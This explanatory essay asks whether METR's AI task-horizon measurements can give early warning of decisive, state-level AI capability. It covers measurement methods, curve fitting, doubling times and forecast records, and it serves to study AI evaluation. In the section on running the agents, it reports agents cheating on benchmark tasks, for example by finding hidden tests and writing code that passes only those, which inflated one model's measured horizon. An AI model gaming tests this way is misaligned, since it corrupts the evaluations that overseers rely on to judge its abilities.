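# Task-horizon trends as an early signal of decisive AI capability

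## What would an early signal of decisive AI capability have to do?

A task horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. A system with a task horizon of five hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon of the best systems has been doubling every few months, and some people treat this trend as an early warning of AI strong enough to decide a contest between states. Whether it can serve as one depends on how METR measures the horizon, what "decisive" means, and what any measurement must do to give useful warning.

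A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, whether or not the laboratory that trained it has released it. A language model on its own only produces text. To make it do a job, engineers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it, so that it can run a program, read the error message and try again. The model and scaffold together form an AI agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models or agents.

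### Decisive capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a technological or other superiority great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". He was thinking chiefly of an AI acting for itself, but writers on international security have since applied the term to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power, and to keep that position indefinitely.

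Decisive capability is AI ability that lets its holder override the military or political resistance of rivals. This bar is lower than Bostrom's, since the holder need not rule the world or rule it forever. It is still high, mainly because a state with nuclear weapons can answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities, and better software does not remove that form of resistance. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), argues that such a system would therefore have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Some cases are harder to classify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes "subnuclear superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure but leaves its nuclear deterrent intact. Such a weapon would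 be decisive only if the victim gave way despite its nuclear arsenal.

Whether an AI capability is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that there need not be an absolute level at which an AI becomes dominant, because dominance usually depends on the gap between the leader and the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one only slightly behind. An indicator based only on the best models can therefore measure the leader's progress but not its lead over rivals.

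Most AI progress is not decisive in this sense. A model that writes most of a bank's software may be worth billions to its maker without changing the military balance, especially if banks in rival countries can buy or build something similar. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. Competitors also need a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI leads to a competitive advantage and how that advantage leads to a worthwhile outcome. Without one, according to the report, AI may deliver more impressive capability than tangible benefit.

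### Weapon or general-purpose technology

Some people expect one developer or state to pull ahead in AI, perhaps within months, and gain a decisive advantage before anyone can catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress became explosive. Such progress would come from AI doing AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate are compressed into months once agents automate that research. Hendrycks and his colleagues compare the possible shift to the introduction of nuclear weapons, and call the extreme outcome a "strategic monopoly" on power.

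The other expectation is that AI will behave like electricity, a general-purpose technology whose power comes from slow and wide adoption across an economy. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors before the motors paid off, and foreign competitors could buy the same motors. A state would likewise gain from AI over years, as its firms, ministries and armed forces reorganised their work, and other states could watch it happen. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that if AI diffused gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state leading its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, leaves the question open, saying that superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape but "is not a given".

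Where to look for a signal depends on which expectation is right. If AI arrives like a weapon, the evidence will appear first in what the newest models can do, possibly inside a laboratory. If it spreads like electricity, adoption figures would be more informative than any test of the best model, and there might never be a decisive date to warn of.

### Leading indicators and warning time

Economists have worked on early warning since the 1930s, when Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compiled a list of statistics that move with the business cycle. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sorts such statistics by when they turn. When a factory's orders weaken, its managers first cut overtime, so average weekly hours, a leading indicator, fall while the economy is still growing. If orders stay weak, the managers dismiss people, and employment, a coincident indicator,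 falls along with general activity. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn too late to give warning, but they help confirm that an earlier movement was real.

Being early is not enough, because people need time to respond. Warning time is the date on which the capability becomes usable, minus the date on which those watching recognise the signal:

*warning time = date of usable capability − date of recognition*

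A signal helps only if the warning time exceeds the time needed to respond. Suppose a state could use a decisive cyberweapon from 1 January 2030, and a rival recognises the signal on 1 July 2029. That gives the rival six months, so even a correct warning comes too late if the rival needs nine months to harden its power grid and military command networks.

People can recognize a signal long after the indicator first moves. The Conference Board's index of ten leading statistics peaked, on average, about eight months before a recession, but according to the Handbook, identifying a peak usually takes more than six months and sometimes years. A workable rule is to wait for a clear decline in the index over six months, with more than half of its components falling. Under that rule, the average lead shrank to five and a half months, and individual leads ranged from zero to a full year across the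 six recessions between 1960 and 1990.

Nuclear safeguards deal with a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "detection time", the longest period that may pass between a diversion of nuclear material and its detection by inspectors. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts how an advisory group proposed figures in 1977 for four goals: the amount of material that matters, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The group could name an amount because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb takes. Nobody has established an equivalent threshold for AI, such as a task horizon or other test score at which a rival's resistance would fail.

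### Five tests

The Conference Board uses six tests to judge candidate statistics, including consistent timing, an economic reason for that timing, smoothness from month to month and prompt publication. Few statistics pass when the Board applies the tests strictly, and the Board says none is ideal. A signal of decisive AI capability has to meet five requirements.

1. **It tracks the right ability.** The skill under measurement has to be the one that would overcome a rival, or a necessary step towards it. Scores on a law examination could climb for years without bearing on the matter.

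2. **It moves before that ability is usable.** A measure that jumps on the day a laboratory finishes the decisive system is a coincident indicator, however accurate.

3. **It moves differently when no decisive capability is coming.** An alarm that rings every day is always ringing before a fire. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of decisive capability in some period at 10%, and then sees the indicator rise steeply. If a steep rise is three times as likely in a world where the capability is coming as in one where it is not, the chance goes up to 25%. If a steep rise is equally likely in both worlds, the chance stays at 10%, no matter how steep the curve.

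4. **Observers can read it through noise.** Greater certainty costs time. An old rule of thumb takes three consecutive monthly falls in the leading index as a sign of recession. Of the 13 such warnings that the Handbook lists between 1959 and 1999, four had no recession within the following year. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall cuts those false alarms to two. It also cuts the warnings that came one to three months ahead of a recession from four to one.

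5. **It reaches those who must act.** Economic statistics are public within weeks. Knowledge of what new AI models can do resides, as Segal observes, primarily in the laboratories that build them, and a government cannot respond to a result it has not seen.

An indicator that does poorly on the last two tests gives less warning time, though better measurement or faster disclosure can recover some of it. Those fixes don't help if the indicator tracks the wrong ability or rises just as steeply when nothing decisive is coming. Economists can check an indicator against past recessions, but there has been no decisive AI capability to check against. The case for any indicator therefore has to rest on an argument about mechanism, covering why this measurement should rise first and why it would look different if the danger were absent.

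False alarms would also do more harm than they do in economics, because a false signal of decisive capability could help start the conflict it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that leaders who expect a rival to gain a strategic monopoly may turn to preventive action, and *Against racing to AGI* expects them to consider both sabotage and military strikes. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to avert a threat to their sovereignty.

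### Why the task horizon became the favoured candidate

The task horizon is well regarded because it is measured in human working time and has grown regularly. An ordinary benchmark yields a percentage that means little outside the test, and the best models soon score close to the maximum. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that this makes forecasting hard, because nobody can predict how the models of 2035 will score on tests that are not yet written. Human working time puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so METR could chart six years of models together, from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considers it the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive, though she works at METR and so is not neutral. She reports that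 horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. METR's November 2026 update found that exponential growth was continuing and that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The chart is known well beyond specialists. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this judgment in order to dispute the chart's influence.

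Time horizons are also easy to misread because they are given in familiar units. A five-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for five hours; METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't cover everything a person can do in five hours, since the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Forecasts of decisive capability tend to extend the scale to months or years. In a January note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) calls speculation about the effects of such long horizons "fraught", partly because the test tasks are self-contained, while most of the months-long tasks that people take on require them to work with others.

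## How is a task horizon measured?

METR measures a horizon by fitting a curve that relates how long each task takes a skilled person to how often an AI agent completes it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the current version of the paper that introduced the measure, describes the procedure. METR has since changed many of the tasks but kept the main steps.

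### Choosing the tasks

METR's TH1.1 task suite, introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 come from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours. The last five are machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, which METR rates at eight hours each. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of thirty, by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors.

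Each task comes with instructions, any starting files it needs, and a program that scores the result. Automatic scoring makes it practical to run thousands of attempts, but it restricts the suite to tasks with a clear, checkable outcome.

METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

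### Timing people

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that about four people typically attempt each task.

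A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times often differ by multiples, so a few very slow attempts would dominate an ordinary average, and because it predicts the agents' results better than the ordinary average does.

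Leaving out failed attempts is more debatable. In the original suite, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the others failed for reasons that do not apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early. They concede that counting only successes probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who succeed tend to be faster.

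For about 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR has no usable human timing and relies on an expert's estimate. These gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks. When it released the suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on these estimates.

### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then starts six independent runs on each task in the suite. The agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text, and the scoring program marks the run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on them.

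Some agents pass tasks by cheating, for instance by finding the hidden tests and writing code that passes only those tests. METR uses language models and keywords to search the transcripts for cheating. Several human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

This check used to be a minor correction, but it can now determine the result. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Two of them are also far above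 the task suite's ceiling, which METR puts at about 16 hours for TH1.1. Beyond the ceiling, the suite has too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart.

### Fitting the success curve

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

*logit p = α − β · log₂(t)*

- *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task.
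- *logit p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). It is 0 at a success rate of 50%, where the odds are even, and about 1.386 at 80%, where they are four to one.
- *t* is the task's human time, here in minutes. Because of the base-2 logarithm, each doubling of *t* adds 1 to log₂(*t*).
- *α* sets the agent's general level. A higher *α* means more success at every task length.
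- *β* is the slope. Each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by *β*, so a large *β* means a steep fall from reliable success to reliable failure.

METR chooses the *α* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the fit. The 50% horizon is the task length *t* at which the curve crosses 50%. The log-odds are zero at that point, so log₂(*t*) = *α*/*β*.

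GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient historical example. METR's published figures at the time were 137 minutes for its 50% horizon and 25 minutes for its 80% horizon. Between those two lengths the log-odds differ by 1.386, and the longer is log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.454 doublings above the shorter. The slope is therefore

*β = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.56*

and *α* is 0.56 × log₂(137), or about 4.0. The curve now gives a prediction for any other length. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, which is about 1.81 doublings above 137, so

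*logit p = −0.56 × 1.81 ≈ −1.01*

and *p* is about 27%. GPT-5 would thus complete roughly one in four tasks more than three times as long as its horizon. The flat slope also works against it on short tasks, because an agent with a 50% horizon of over two hours still fails a fifth of the time on tasks of 25 minutes.

To estimate the uncertainty in a horizon, METR draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. For GPT-5, the 95% interval ran from a little over one hour to nearly five. The estimate also depends on the task suite. When METR re-estimated the 50% horizon of the same model on the TH1.1 suite, the result changed to 214 minutes.

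### Common misreadings

In its January note, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The formula does not include the agent's own running time.

METR times people who are new to the problem, so even in software work, a two-hour horizon does not cover every job that takes an experienced employee two hours. Kwa and colleagues examined this effect using a few real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than expected from the maintainers' times. A two-hour horizon is thus closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an established employee could.

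The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over different tasks, and an agent's chance of completing a particular one may be close to 0% or 100%. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A person given eight hours does not necessarily have an eight-hour horizon. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the people they had timed, whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task, and got a horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider that figure artificially low because so many people gave up early for the sake of their pay. An agent whose horizon exceeds 90 minutes has therefore not necessarily overtaken human professionals, and a horizon of eight hours does not make an agent equal to a person given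 a working day.

### The half-life model

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

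*p = 2^(−t/h)*

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model is consistent with a long task being a series of smaller ones, where the agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them and does not recover.

If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of two minutes.

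GPT-5's published ratio was 25/137, or 0.18, well short of 0.32. Part of that shortfall came from an error in METR's fitting program. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) reported that the program had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted the original suite's data without the penalty and obtained a steeper curve for GPT-5, equivalent to *β* ≈ 0.77 in the formula above, which implies a ratio of about 0.29. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio also rose. Its first published horizons, 59 and 15 minutes, gave a ratio of 0.25. METR's figures from March 2026, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes, are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Because the ratio changes so much with the fitting method, it is poor evidence for or against a constant failure rate.

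Ord himself gave up the constant rate in February 2026, on different grounds. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. This Weibull curve has an extra number, *k*:

*p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)*

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimate was below 1 for every model. Ord found this convincing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and noted that *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and had changed little over the years. Newer models had improved because their failure rate was lower throughout the task. For the human professionals *k* was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

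The three curves below all pass through GPT-5's 137 minutes at 50%, and the logistic one uses the slope from its original published figures.

| Success curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.56 | 25 minutes | 28 seconds | 27% |
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 23% |

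The logistic and Weibull curves disagree most at a 99% success rate, where METR has the least data. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull as more plausible in advance, but he concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

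### What a horizon curve cannot show

In November 2026, Zhao proved that a horizon curve cannot support a conclusion that readers might draw from Hamilton's result, that agents become less likely to make errors as they get further into a task. The curve compares different tasks of different lengths, and tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Within each task the failure rate is constant. The agent completes about 47% of two-hour tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to all tasks, the agent would complete 22% of four-hour tasks, the square of its two-hour success rate. It completes 38%, because almost all its successes at that length come from the easy half. An analyst who saw only the combined curve would infer that the failure rate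 falls as a task goes on, even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao proves that, in a model where difficulty varies between tasks, any logistic or Weibull horizon curve is compatible with a failure rate that rises during the task, however precisely METR measures the curve. A logistic curve is also compatible with a constant or falling rate if its slope is below about 0.69 on the scale used here, but a steeper curve is compatible only with a rising rate.

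The fitted curve leaves out how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of six runs on one task either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% if the runs had been independent draws from the curve. Success therefore depends largely on the particular task. Zhao used this agreement to estimate the failure rate within tasks and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models on METR's original suite, the data suggested a rising rate.

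That last finding is fragile because it requires several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, and on TH1.1 it disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks with measured human times. It could arise because errors accumulate as an agent works, or because tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Separating these explanations would require experiments on the same task at several lengths. Until someone runs them, no extrapolation from the 50% horizon to near-certain success has a firm basis.

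### Reliability in high-stakes use

Low reliability matters more when failure has worse consequences. A state planning to disable a rival's command network in one stroke could not accept a 50% chance of success, since a failed attempt might expose the operation and provoke a response. It would need to consider something like the 99% horizon, which may be minutes or seconds when the 50% horizon is hours. METR's tasks also capture little of this risk, because a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of them.

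Failure matters much less where an agent can try in private and check the result. Someone searching for a flaw in a copy of a rival's software can discard every failed attempt and keep the one that works. At a success rate of 27%, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 79% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, as the unanimous runs show, and repetition does not help with a task the agent always fails. But an attacker with many possible targets needs only some of them to be easy enough for the agent. For such work, the 50% horizon could understate what an agent can achieve.

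The same difference affects warning time. Ord calculated that if the failure rate were constant and horizons doubled every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after the 50% horizon. With Hamilton's curve and *k* = 0.6, the 99% lag grows to about six years. Faster doubling would shorten both lags. A capability that has to work the first time could therefore arrive years after the 50% horizon reaches the length of the task, while one that tolerates repeated failure might be usable before then.

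## How fast has the horizon grown, and how well has the trend predicted?

The 50% horizon of the best public models grew from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in November 2026. The growth has been close to exponential, and since 2024 it has outpaced most forecasts based on the trend.

### The record

OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models. The intervals are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

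| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
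| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | by May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | by November 2026 | about a working week | – |

The GPT-2 figure appears in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). METR published the figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 with TH1.1 in January 2026, before it corrected a fitting error. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figure, which Cotra quotes, already includes the correction.

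The last row relies on a press account. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR measured this on TH2, its newer suite of longer and more open-ended tasks, so the figure is not strictly comparable with those above it. The calculations below count a work week as 40 hours.

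Between May and November 2026, METR had no reliable time-horizon estimate for the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. In a November summary, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks (those whose results a program can check quickly). That comparison does not measure how long a task either model can do. METR also skips some releases and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

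### Doubling times

To estimate a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for models that were the best of their time, and fits a straight line. The doubling time is how long the line takes to rise by one doubling. The result depends heavily on where the line starts. These are METR's estimates from January 2026, with 95% intervals where it gave them:

| Models released | Original suite | TH1.1 | Yearly growth at the TH1.1 rate |
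|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the pre-2023 models on TH1.1, so the long-run figure in that column uses their original horizons. The often-quoted "seven months" is METR's rounded figure for 2019 to 2025.

METR published a new estimate of the horizon's doubling time on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports the estimate as about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 200 hours around July 2027. The new doubling time is just over half the original seven months. Newsroom America, however, describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, which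 makes the pace look almost unchanged.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the points on the chart would be too high, but the slope would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could change the slope as well.

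Even a large error in the estimated horizon length changes forecast dates fairly little. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which shifts the arrival of a given horizon by about 23 months if horizons double every seven months, or by a year if they double every 3.6 months.

Equal doublings of the horizon do not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of different lengths are for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was above it by early 2025. Some of the speed-up since 2023 may therefore reflect how little difficulty increases across that range. This cannot explain the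 growth from one hour to twelve over the following year, because difficulty rises steadily with length for those longer tasks.

### Why growth might be exponential

METR fits an exponential because it matched the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But a good fit to past data is weak support for any one curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable statistical models fit the TH1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts. An extrapolation is easier to defend if there is a reason for the curve's shape.

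One candidate starts from small errors. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the agent fails each with probability *ε*, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing it is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps at the 50% horizon:

*n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε*

The approximation holds when *ε* is small. If each step takes a person one minute, an agent that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 minutes. At 0.5% it is 138 minutes, and at 0.25% it is 277. The horizon is proportional to 1/*ε*, so if the error rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months.

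This would also explain why a modest-looking improvement can have large effects. Raising the success rate on single steps from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain on a benchmark near its maximum, but it doubles the length of task the agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper in which METR introduced the measure, similarly observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for each step.

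This is the half-life model from the previous section, counted in steps instead of minutes, and it has the same weaknesses. With Hamilton's Weibull curve, where *k* is about 0.6, cutting the failure rate by a third at every point in the task is enough to double the horizon. In either version, the horizon still grows exponentially, but only if errors keep falling by the same proportion each month, and the model does not explain why they would.

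### Compute and reinforcement learning

Growth in compute, the computation that laboratories use for training, may be one reason horizons have grown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year and that horizons had grown at the same rate. If the error rate is inversely proportional to compute, horizons would double every 6.6 months when compute grows 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the long-run trend. If compute growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, they would double about every 20 months. The matching growth rates don't establish that compute caused the trend, because training methods and data also changed over those years.

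Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than this relation predicts. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in those two fields. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, unlike the setting that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The contrast supports the explanation only weakly, because Epoch AI had just a year of data on that test from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

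Part of the speed-up may be temporary if reinforcement learning caused it. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the compute, another tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. It estimated that two years at twice the usual speed would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

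METR's November 2026 estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no such slowdown, although a trend fitted across many releases responds slowly to the latest few. A crude comparison does suggest a slowdown, since the rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in November implies a doubling time of about five and a half months. But this is weak evidence because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide and the two task suites are so different. The prediction also has another year to run.

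### The trend as a forecaster

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it expected that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. Horizons on METR's tasks reached about a working week after 20 months, four months before the early end of that range. However, a 50% horizon on mostly technical tasks is a narrower achievement than the one METR described.

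Ryan Greenblatt reassessed the pace in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He had thought it plausible that horizons would already be at eight hours, but they were at a little over two. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He suspected that the faster growth in 2025 might be a one-time jump with o3, and expected a doubling about every 170 days over the following two years. That would mean two-week horizons around the start of 2028.

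He also lowered the chance he gave AI of fully automating AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to about 15%. One reason was that he saw only about a 25% chance that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would have required the horizon to double every 96 days.

Horizons have since grown faster than Greenblatt forecast. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on TH1.1, his forecast of a doubling every 170 days gives about 24 hours by 20 November 2026, while METR found roughly 40 hours on its new suite. The 135-day doubling time he had measured for 2025 gives almost exactly 40. The match is partly luck, because both figures are rough. Still, the pace he measured was a better guide than his expectation of a slowdown.

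Cotra made a similar mistake five months later. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, she forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take the number literally, since its interval ran to 66 hours. She was more impressed by the individual results. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that METR rated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also written a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) from a very precise specification, which would take a person working alone weeks or months. On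 5 March she concluded that agents were unlikely to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

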